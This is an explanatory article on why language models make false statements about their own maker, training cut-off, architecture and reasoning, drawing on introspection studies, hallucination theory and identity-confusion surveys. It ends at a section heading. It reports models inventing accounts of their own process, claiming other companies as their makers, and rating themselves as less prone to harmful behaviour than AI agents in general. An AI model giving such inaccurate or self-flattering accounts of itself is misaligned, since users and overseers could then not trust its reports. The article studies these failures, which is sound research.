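# Why language models confabulate about their own training, architecture and reasoning

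## What would it take for a language model to know something about itself?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about themselves as fluently as questions about anything else, but some of their answers are false. A model may name the wrong company as its maker, give the wrong year for the end of its training, or describe steps it never took to reach an answer. Researchers call such statements confabulations, a term from the study of patients with damaged memories, who fill the gaps with invented recollections without meaning to deceive anyone.

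*Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a 2026 survey of 190 models posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a Google model that was asked in English "What should I call you?" It answered "You can call me ChatGPT", and added that it had no personal name but was happy to go by that one. ChatGPT is made by OpenAI, a competitor of Google, and nothing in the conversation had suggested the name. The median model in the survey gave a wrong name in under 1 per cent of its answers, but a low error rate does not explain how a model comes to give the right name.

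### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, describes two main stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network to train it to predict how each text continues. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others.

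The assistant is in a sense a character. Developers format a conversation as a script with parts for the user and the "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. According to *The persona selection model*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a model fresh from pretraining writes what such a character would plausibly say, and post-training adjusts the character without changing this basic arrangement. A model asked "Who made you?" is therefore, to begin with, working out what an AI assistant in a script would reply.

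Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed. The context, which is the text the model reads before it writes, changes between conversations. It consists of any instructions from the company running the service (the system prompt), the user's messages, and whatever the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. As the context passes through the layers, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and finally a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. A sampling step then picks one, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The chosen word or fragment is added to the context, and the computation runs again. Many recent models write out working in this way, called the chain of thought, before the answer.

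A language model has no file it can consult to find out about itself. Its weights are the product of training but don't include a log of it. The network does not receive the sampling temperature as input. Even the model's own earlier turns reach it largely as text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model given the transcript of another model's conversation would carry on as though it had been the speaker. Later computation can still access activations from earlier in the context, but whether models use them when they talk about themselves has to be tested by experiment.

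### Confabulating, lying and reciting

In late 2024, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model produced six lines of verse and a six-step account of the process, from brainstorming to revision. According to the last step, it had "read the poem aloud several times" and made small changes until it felt right. The model could not read anything aloud, and it was not the kind that works through a chain of thought before answering. Comșa and Shanahan allow that parts of the account can be read charitably. "Thinking about" elephants, for example, might loosely describe activations that represent the features of elephants. But they see no sign that any such activations caused the report, and they think imitation is a much more likely explanation, because the training text contains so many accounts by human writers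 of how they work.

Calling this a lie would require evidence that the model somewhere represented the poem's real history and gave a different one in order to be believed. Evidence from a comparable case points the other way. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, reports that DeepSeek V3 introduced itself as ChatGPT and wrote in its reasoning, "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what happens in a network, so the line doesn't prove that the model wasn't lying, but maintaining a false identity in its own reasoning seems an unlikely way for a model to deceive someone.

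Confabulations can still be biased in a particular direction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would behave in certain ways, and separately how often "capable AI agents in general" would. For harmful behaviours, the models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for the generic agent. Models that had learned in training to describe themselves favourably would produce this gap just as readily as models that intended to mislead.

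A correct answer can show just as little self-knowledge. Suppose Google uses post-training to teach a model to say that it is Gemini and that Google made it. The reply is true, but the model would say the same thing if Google sold it and the buyer renamed it.

### Six kinds of fact and four routes to them

"Itself" covers a good deal, and the facts in question sit in quite different places.

| Kind of fact | Typical question | Where the truth lies |
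|---|---|---|
| Maker and name | Which company built you? | The developer's decisions and records |
| Training | When does your training data end? | The developer's records, with traces in what the model knows |
| Design | Are you a transformer? Is your temperature high? | The network's structure and the software that runs it |
| Knowledge and ability | Do you know the answer to this? | The weights, as tests bring them out |
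| Habits of behaviour | Do you give way when a user pushes back? | The weights, as many repeated trials bring them out |
| Process behind an answer | How did you arrive at that? | The activations at the time of the answer |

A true statement about any of these could arise by one of four routes, or by a mixture. One is text about the model in its training data. Pretraining supplies little of this, since most of the text predates the model and many of the facts are arbitrary, so they can't be worked out from other knowledge. For post-training, though, a developer can write text specifically for this purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document that Anthropic uses in training, states that Anthropic trains Claude, that Claude can lack persistent memory and that many instances of it can run at once. It also states that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective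 reports reflect what is actually happening inside it. A Claude model that hedges in those terms may therefore have learned the hedge from a text.

Text in the context can also tell a model about itself at the moment of use. If the system prompt gives a name and a maker, the model can simply repeat them. Because such prompts can distort surveys of how models identify themselves, *Who do LLMs self-identify as* screened out services that add hidden instructions. It detected them by sending the word "hi" and checking whether the service counted more than about ten tokens of input. Hidden instructions can also mask a model's identity, so a model that relies on them knows only what the operator wants it to know about itself.

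Models can also infer things about themselves as an outsider would, from their own output or from general knowledge of AI systems. Comșa and Shanahan tested this with temperature. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature setting, it usually denied having one. They then told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the sentence. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly concluded that its temperature was high. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading that someone took while he slept, and announces that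 he has a fever. He may be right, but anyone who read the thermometer could have concluded the same thing.

The remaining route is access to internal states, where something in the activations shapes the report without first being written out as text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this with concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model to see whether the model reports it. Models sometimes did, but usually failed. A network also does not read its weights as data, so a fact stored in the weights can enter a report this way only if it affects the activations while the model is answering.

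A model can learn its maker and name only from the two kinds of text. Who owns a model doesn't affect its activations, and inferring either one from general knowledge is risky, because the assistant described most often in the training text may be another company's. This is one plausible reason a Google model might say it is ChatGPT. It is a little easier for a model to learn when its training data ends, because a developer can state the date and, failing that, the model can guess from the most recent events it can recall.

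A language model can infer some facts about its own design from general knowledge of the field, but not others. Most leading models are transformers, a network architecture that uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of its input. If a model has learned this, its claim to be a transformer will very probably be right, but the same reasoning can't establish how many layers it has.

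A model can learn about its own knowledge and abilities by any of the four routes, so it is hard to tell which one it has used. A developer can tell a model, in training or in the system prompt, that it cannot search the web. A model can also estimate its confidence from its outputs, using a method that Comșa and Shanahan describe, by generating several answers to the same question and checking how far they agree. It may also have an internal signal of confidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which larger models were well calibrated about their own answers, meaning that answers they rated 80 per cent likely to be right were right about 80 per cent of the time. But the words "I am uncertain about this answer" don't prove that a model has such a signal because, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, they may only repeat what people,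 or earlier AI systems, tend to write at that point in a text.

The evidence on whether models have internal access to their own habits is mixed. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models Blandfort and Pawar tested, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0 per cent of the time in every school and university subject they tried. In their worked example, it also answered 0 per cent for AI assistants in general. Across all their tests, the correlation between what models predicted of themselves from a description of the situation and what they then did was only +0.04. When the models were asked about AI agents in general, the correlation was +0.16. The models seem to have been inferring their own behaviour from a general and rather inaccurate picture of AI assistants. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an experiment in which a model trained on examples of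 insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", though its training had never included such descriptions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that after sustained fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) on decisions embodying a preference, models could come to report the preference accurately without being trained to report it. Both results make internal access to a habit more credible, but researchers had just trained those habits in deliberately, and a model's ordinary tendencies may leave much weaker internal traces.

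Nobody can have written down the process behind a particular answer in advance. A model that produced a chain of thought can reread it. Without one, the model can offer a general story about how such answers come about, as Gemini did with its elephants, but an account that was both true and specific to that answer would have to come from the activations.

### Accuracy and grounding

Lindsey treats accuracy and grounding as separate requirements. A report is accurate if it is true of the model. It is grounded if it depends causally on what it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report. He gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. This report is accurate but not grounded, because the model did not inspect its own architecture to produce it.

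This sentence depends on the architecture only through the engineers, who would presumably have trained the model to name something else if they had built something else. If the network changed but the training text did not, the sentence would stay the same. Concept injection performs the corresponding test directly, by altering the internal state while leaving the text unchanged.

Grounding does not guarantee truth either. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy responds to every change in the weight of the person standing on it, but its reading is always wrong. Grounding also does not have to run through the model's internals. In the elephant-sentence experiment, the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the style affected the model's judgment of its temperature. Comșa and Shanahan called this a minimal case of introspection. Lindsey's definition rules it out, because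 he also requires that the influence not pass through the model's own written output. Song and colleagues found that the link was fragile. They repeated the exercise with four other models and varied the instruction, which mostly determined the style of the sentence. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting.

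An accurate report without grounding is only as reliable as the text it is based on, and it can go out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own past behaviour. This could improve the models' predictions about that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so a tuned model was partly describing how it had behaved before the tuning.

Grounding matters more for some facts than for others. To say who made it, a model only needs to have reliably learned a true statement, and the only difficulty is supplying that statement. An ungrounded explanation of why the model gave a certain answer is worth little, because a stock explanation that happens to fit is right only by luck.

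## Why can a model not learn the facts of its own making from its training text?

When a developer collects the text for pretraining, the model does not exist yet and may not have a name. Apart from leaks and early announcements, the text therefore does not include the model's size, its final name or the end date of its training data. The text may mention Google and OpenAI millions of times, but it does not show which company is training the model.

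A model that lacks a fact could say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical account of why models tend to make something up instead. They use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, which includes a model's confabulations about itself. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

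### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues begin with the task of sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors, which looks easier than writing. They call it the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn in the same proportions as in the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. Someone who has read enough correct English will do well on spelling items because spelling follows rules. But no rule makes one date look more valid than another, so nobody can judge an item such as "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" without having come across his birthday.

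Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might produce. Kalai and colleagues accept a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly, unless it is poorly calibrated:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
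- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors. For a birthday there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces the statements above the threshold and how often those same statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

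The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These errors therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's writing as of the test. If the valid statements that the model wrongly rejects account for 20 per cent of valid text, and the model is well calibrated, then statements below the threshold also account for 20 per cent of what it writes. Valid statements can make up little of that 20 per cent, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must therefore be errors.

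The inequality also holds for models that never err. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, check it against a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. As a sorter, this model rejects every valid statement except its own, so the first term is close to 1. But δ is also close to 1, because the model always produces a sentence that is fairly rare in real text. The terms cancel in a similar way for a model that only recites its training text. Suppose that text covers 80 per cent of what valid text would contain. The model wrongly rejects the other 20 per cent, so it gets 10 per cent of the test wrong. It also produces familiar statements 100 per cent of the time when they should make up only 80 per cent, so δ is 20 per cent and the inequality does not require the model to make any errors.

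Pretraining works against both of these escapes because it adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. If a model produces the statements above the threshold too often, scaling down all their probabilities by a common factor would improve its score, and Kalai and colleagues show that the initial rate of improvement is exactly δ. By the end of training, the model should already have made such a simple improvement. Consistent with this, the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning afterwards made its calibration worse.

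### Facts that follow no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), the earlier paper on which this work builds, separates systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, from arbitrary ones, such as a certain Alexa Wilkins having had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has learned how numbers are ordered will correctly compare pairs it has never seen, but it could not infer an unrecorded lunch from anything it learned. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if the same predictor wrote sentences about people's lunches by itself, almost all of them would be false.

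Kalai and Vempala estimated how often a model will encounter an arbitrary fact that its training text left out, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a text mentions Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two strangers once each, for ten mentions in total. If we remove one mention at random, the other nine still supply the date unless the mention was of a stranger's birthday, which happens in two cases out of ten. By the same reasoning, the next mention from the same source has a roughly 20 per cent chance of being about a birthday that the text has not covered.

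The singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of mentions. The missing mass is the share of future mentions that would be of facts not seen before. With a million independent samples, the two differ by at most about 0.6 percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from this that simple counts in the training data are enough to estimate a hallucination rate, provided that the model is well calibrated.

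Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model hallucinates on arbitrary facts at a rate close to the singleton rate or higher. Their model of the problem had no questions in it and no way of saying "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds both. Each question has a single correct answer, which chance has picked from a set of candidates independently of every other question, and the training text either gives that answer or abstains. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

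err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). In the paper's own example, 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, and a pretrained model should then hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts. The corrections are small if the data are plentiful. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the second and third terms take off about half a percentage point each, which leaves a floor of 19 per cent. With only a million examples, the third term alone takes off almost 12 points and the floor drops below 8 per cent.

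The lower bound on the error rate cannot be much higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and otherwise picks among the candidates with equal probability, and its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 samples of film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By varying how often records repeated, they moved the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. That is half what the singleton rate alone would suggest, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration,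 which also rose. The results therefore support the direction of the relationship better than its exact size.

Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples could cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent. The repetition makes a model overconfident about what it has already seen, but it cannot supply a fact that the text does not contain.

### Ten possible makers

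Kalai and colleagues do not apply their theorems to what a model knows about itself, so doing so is an inference, though their proof lends itself to this. Training cannot depend on an answer that is missing from the training text, so the proof treats missing answers as if they were picked at random after training. This is a mathematical fiction for a person's birthday, but it can be literally true for a model's name, because the developer can choose the name after the weights are fixed.

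A fact of this sort never appears in the training text, so it belongs to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates from facts that appear exactly once. Here we already know the fact is missing, so we can skip the estimate and apply the first inequality directly.

Take a model fresh from pretraining and ask it who made it. Suppose that ten companies are equally plausible, that one of them is the right answer, and that "I don't know" is not an option. The model gives each company a probability of 1/10. There are nine possible errors, so the threshold is 1/9, and the model rejects all ten companies because 1/10 is smaller. It is right to reject the nine wrong ones, which make up half of the test, and wrong to reject the true maker, which makes up the other half, so err_iiv is 1/2. No answer lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is

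err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/9 − 0 = 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

The model's true error rate is 90 per cent, so in this case the bound is nearly exact.

Some companies are more famous than others. Suppose the model puts 60 per cent on one famous but wrong maker and spreads the remaining 40 per cent evenly over the other nine. The famous name is now above the threshold, so the model wrongly accepts it and still wrongly rejects the true maker, which brings err_iiv to 1/2 + 1/18, or 5/9. But δ rises to 0.6, because the model gives the famous name 60 per cent of the time and error-free text would never give it. The bound loosens to 10/9 − 1/9 − 0.6 = 0.4, or 40 per cent, while the true error rate rises to about 96 per cent, so a low bound is not evidence that a model is doing well.

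Calling this model miscalibrated is a little unfair, because the theory measures δ against an ideal text in which every answer to "Who made you?" is true of the new model. In real text, other assistants give the answers. If 60 per cent of them name OpenAI, a model that names OpenAI 60 per cent of the time matches the frequency in its training text exactly. Kalai and colleagues do allow for errors in training text, which models copy, and for users' questions that differ from those in the text. Transcripts of other assistants combine the two problems, because ChatGPT's true statement "OpenAI made me" is false when a Google model repeats it.

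The theorem gives a reason why a pretrained model without the relevant fact will err, but it does not predict which name the model will give, because that depends on the text about earlier models. Nearly all the chatbots that people use have been through post-training, so the figure of 89 per cent does not describe them. In the survey of 190 models, the typical model rarely gave a wrong name.

The bound is useless for yes-or-no questions. "Did OpenAI make you?" has one valid answer and one error, so the threshold is 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the model rejects both answers, err_iiv is 1/2, and the bound is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. A model that answers by coin toss is wrong half of the time, but the bound shows only that its error rate is at least 0. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option. It allows other thresholds and gives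 a minimum error rate of 50 per cent for the coin-tossing model. An ignorant model can still look much better informed in a survey of yes-or-no questions than in one that asks for a name.

### Where the argument weakens

Some facts about a model follow a pattern, such as that it is a transformer, and the argument does not apply to them. Kalai and Vempala make the same exception for what they call predictable eaters, people whose lunches are so regular that a model could learn the habit and hallucinate less. Their simplest result requires every unseen candidate to be equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same bounds, describes their looser condition, in which a candidate may be up to r times as likely as the average one. The guarantee weakens as r grows. Even a model's number of layers is not perfectly arbitrary, because an informed guesser would favour some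 numbers.

The argument also weakens as text about AI accumulates. People write about a model after its release, and its successors train on what they wrote. The training text for a new Claude or Gemini model will include many statements about who makes Claude and Gemini. These help only if the model has some reason to identify itself as one or the other, and pretraining alone gives it little. But once a system prompt or post-training supplies the model's name, it can infer its maker from the training text.

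The same does not hold for size or training cut-off, which change from version to version. The training text may contain a specific answer that was true of the model's predecessor, and a model that has learned to call itself by the family name could easily repeat it. The singleton rate would not predict this error, because the outdated fact may appear thousands of times.

A model can get a fact wrong even if its training text repeats it often. Scholars mention their books and articles in many places, so by the singleton argument models should rarely get references wrong, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this happens because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model could therefore misstate a fact about itself that its training text covered well.

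The most important limit is that the bounds apply to calibrated models, and post-training can leave a model uncalibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers can also use post-training to add the missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination at first and raised it later.

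Recognizing a gap may also take less ability than filling it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. By the same reasoning, a model would not need to have learned its own size to infer that its pretraining text could hardly have contained that figure.

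### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training has not made models routinely say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including an abstention. A model that guesses "10 September" when asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has none. Whatever the model believes, some answer has at least a small chance of being right, so the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that an abstention could score below a fair answer with hallucinations in it.

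Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour one that gives more false answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was right 20.6 per cent of the time and wrong 76.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2 per cent of the questions, was right on 16.0 per cent and wrong on 20.8 per cent. o4-mini therefore ranked higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2, so it had ranked lower before because it abstained more often.

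Their alternative is to take points off for errors and to state the penalty in the question itself. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip.) An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the model does better to abstain.

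| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 10% sure | If 60% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school examinations and in AI research. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals, to tell the model the penalty in advance and to include it in the tests developers already compete on. They tested this with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 per cent, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The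 three other models in the experiment showed the same reversal. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

It is uncertain how far this explains models' false statements about themselves. The ten benchmarks cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and none tests what a model knows about its own making. Such grading could affect self-reports only by instilling a general habit of guessing, which is plausible, but these experiments did not measure it.

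A penalty also prevents a wrong answer only if the model's confidence in that answer is below the threshold. The model with ten equally plausible makers would abstain at any threshold above 0.1. The model that puts 60 per cent on the famous wrong maker would still name it at a threshold of 0.5, because its expected score is a gain of 0.2 points, but it would lose 1 point. A model that gave the same wrong name every time would also pass the consistency check. Penalties could correct such a model only if developers included questions about how it was made in post-training and graded the answers against their own records.

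## What do models get wrong about their maker, their training cut-off and their design?

### The wrong company

When a user asked Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, in Chinese whether the Chinese search company Baidu had developed it, Bard answered that Baidu had and Google had not. It gave the same answer when the user switched to English. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected several such cases, which they called "identity confusion", and then tested 27 models with 77 questions. Seven of the models, or 26 per cent, gave a false account of themselves. One false answer was enough for a model to count as confused, so the figure reveals little about how often the models gave false answers. The most common error, at 63 per cent of those observed, was naming the wrong creator.

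Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had appeared to say that OpenAI developed it and had sent a user to an OpenAI web page. When Li and colleagues later tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same prepared statement naming iFlytek.

Two years later, *Just Ask* (2026), a paper mainly about extracting system prompts, reported a similar share, with 11 of 41 models (27 per cent) naming another developer as their own, most often OpenAI. This is compatible with the typical model's very low error rate in the survey of 190, because a model can count as confused even if it gives a wrong name only once in many answers.

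The result also depends on how one asks. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of four models that write a chain of thought before answering. The test used the companies' programming interfaces instead of their consumer apps. The models gave the right family name, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials. Older models without a chain of thought were easier to confuse.

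In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) expected most models to answer a plain question correctly, so they hid the question in puzzles, pictures and stories. One prompt asked how a museum label about the model would read fifty years from now. Google's Gemini models ran the conversations, asked up to three follow-up questions when an answer was evasive, and graded the results. Each of the 16 tested models had 120 conversations, or 90 if it could not read images.

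The strict score is the share of conversations in which a model made an unhedged, first-person false claim about its identity. MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 82 per cent, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus in 74 per cent and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 in 61 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, xAI's Grok-4.1-fast and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B almost never did. Some newer versions scored far lower than their predecessors, with Kimi-K2.6 at 11 per cent and Qwen3.6-Plus at 14 per cent.

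Some of the prompts invite fiction, so a false answer to them may mean little. But in one, a user had lost track of which model he was using and wanted to find the right website to manage his subscription. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 gave a false identity in all ten conversations that began this way. Qwen3.5-Plus, which performed so badly overall, did so only once. Another prompt had the model write a poem about itself and then asked who it really was, with the instruction "Don't add false details". Five models gave a false identity all ten times.

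Krishna and Jain did not have people grade the full set. They checked a sample and found that the grading model had been inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged ones. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 82 per cent and almost nothing is too wide to come from inconsistent grading. The false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Web text or another model's answers?

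A model could pick up a false name from other assistants' transcripts on the web. It could also pick one up through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often a competitor's. The model may then learn the competitor's name along with the answers.

Bard's claim about Baidu seems to come from web text. Chinese text about chatbots presumably mentions Baidu's chatbot more often than English text does, and Google had no obvious reason to train Bard on the outputs of Baidu's model.

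Web text may also explain more of the results in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) than its title suggests. The study used a program that repeatedly rewrote its prompts to draw out false identities. After pretraining alone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B claimed to be another known model in 20.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.1 per cent after post-training. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 28.8 to 8.2 per cent. Lee and colleagues interpret the high early rates as a sign of more distillation. But a model at that stage has mostly learned from web text, which they note contains the outputs of other models.

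Their prompts may also have supplied some of the names the models gave. When they left out every prompt that contained identity-related words, the rate for DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 25 to 7 per cent.

Other evidence points to distillation. Of the false identities that Lee and colleagues drew from Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919, 32 per cent referred to Claude, in wording very close to Claude's own. Those from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. One company's models presumably learn from much the same web text, so web text alone would not easily explain why their false identities referred to different competitors.

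Writing style offers a way to check a model's origin without relying on what the model calls itself. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes an experiment in which recent models had to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was good at recognizing early releases of Kimi and Qwen, but it attributed nearly every text by the newer Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, which suggests that these models no longer write like their predecessors. The models tested as detectors also attributed most of MiniMax-M2.5's texts to Claude. M2.5 did worst in STEMMA, and it came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic accused MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that accusation, and Krishna and Jain call their own evidence on distillation correlational, but the style result makes the accusation considerably more credible.

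Li and colleagues concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not copying, because the confused models used parts of speech in clearly different proportions. This is good evidence that none of them was just another company's model relabeled, as critics had suspected of Spark. It is weaker evidence against distillation, since a model could learn from another's answers without using parts of speech in the same proportions.

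Even where distillation took place, it does not determine what a model will say. According to Anthropic, Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen versions 3.5 to 3.7, yet the STEMMA score fell by 60 points between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT's outputs, but when Lee and colleagues tested it, it mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together. They infer that Microsoft's team was careful with the examples about identity. Both explanations are probably right for some models, and a false name alone can't show which applies.

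Someone who needs to know which model is behind a service may do better to ask it unrelated questions than to ask what it is. In *Forty Questions* (2026), forty one-word answers to requests such as "Name a fruit" were enough to identify the right model from 94 candidates 92.5 per cent of the time.

### How Tülu 3 learned its maker too well

A model needs very few examples in post-training to learn who made it. The American research institute Ai2 has published the post-training data for its model Tülu 3. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, lists 24 hard-coded prompts, which Ai2 repeated to make 240, among 939,344 prompts in the first stage of post-training. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts only 220 prompts about the model's identity, or about one in 4,300, possibly because Ai2 also removed examples containing certain words, such as "OpenAI".

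These prompts taught Tülu 3 that Ai2 had made it, but they also led it to say at times that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues give the example of Claude, which Anthropic announced in March 2023. Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1, which was pretrained on text up to December 2023, so that text probably included the right answer.

Murray and colleagues traced the error with a program that works backwards from a bad answer. It describes the faulty part of the answer in words, finds the 1,000 closest descriptions of answers in the training data, and counts the features their prompts share. The top feature was a question about who created an AI model. It appeared in 212 of the 1,000 prompts, which is nearly all of the 220 such prompts in the training data.

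The likely reason is that these examples fit two rules equally well: "if someone asks who made *you*, say Ai2" and "if someone asks who made an AI model, say Ai2". Only an example about another company's model could rule out the second. Removing text that mentioned OpenAI, presumably to stop Tülu 3 from claiming to be ChatGPT, may have taken out some examples that would have helped, though nobody has tested this.

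The tracing program finds correlations, but Murray and colleagues studied a similar error in a controlled experiment. About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts asked questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with answers that corrected the false premise. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true inventions, made the mistake less often. Contrasting examples would probably also reduce models' errors about their makers.

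Here the model applied its own answer to other assistants, whereas the Google model that called itself ChatGPT applied another assistant's answer to itself. In both cases, the model had learned an answer to a kind of question without learning whom the answer was about.

### Finding out when a model's knowledge ends

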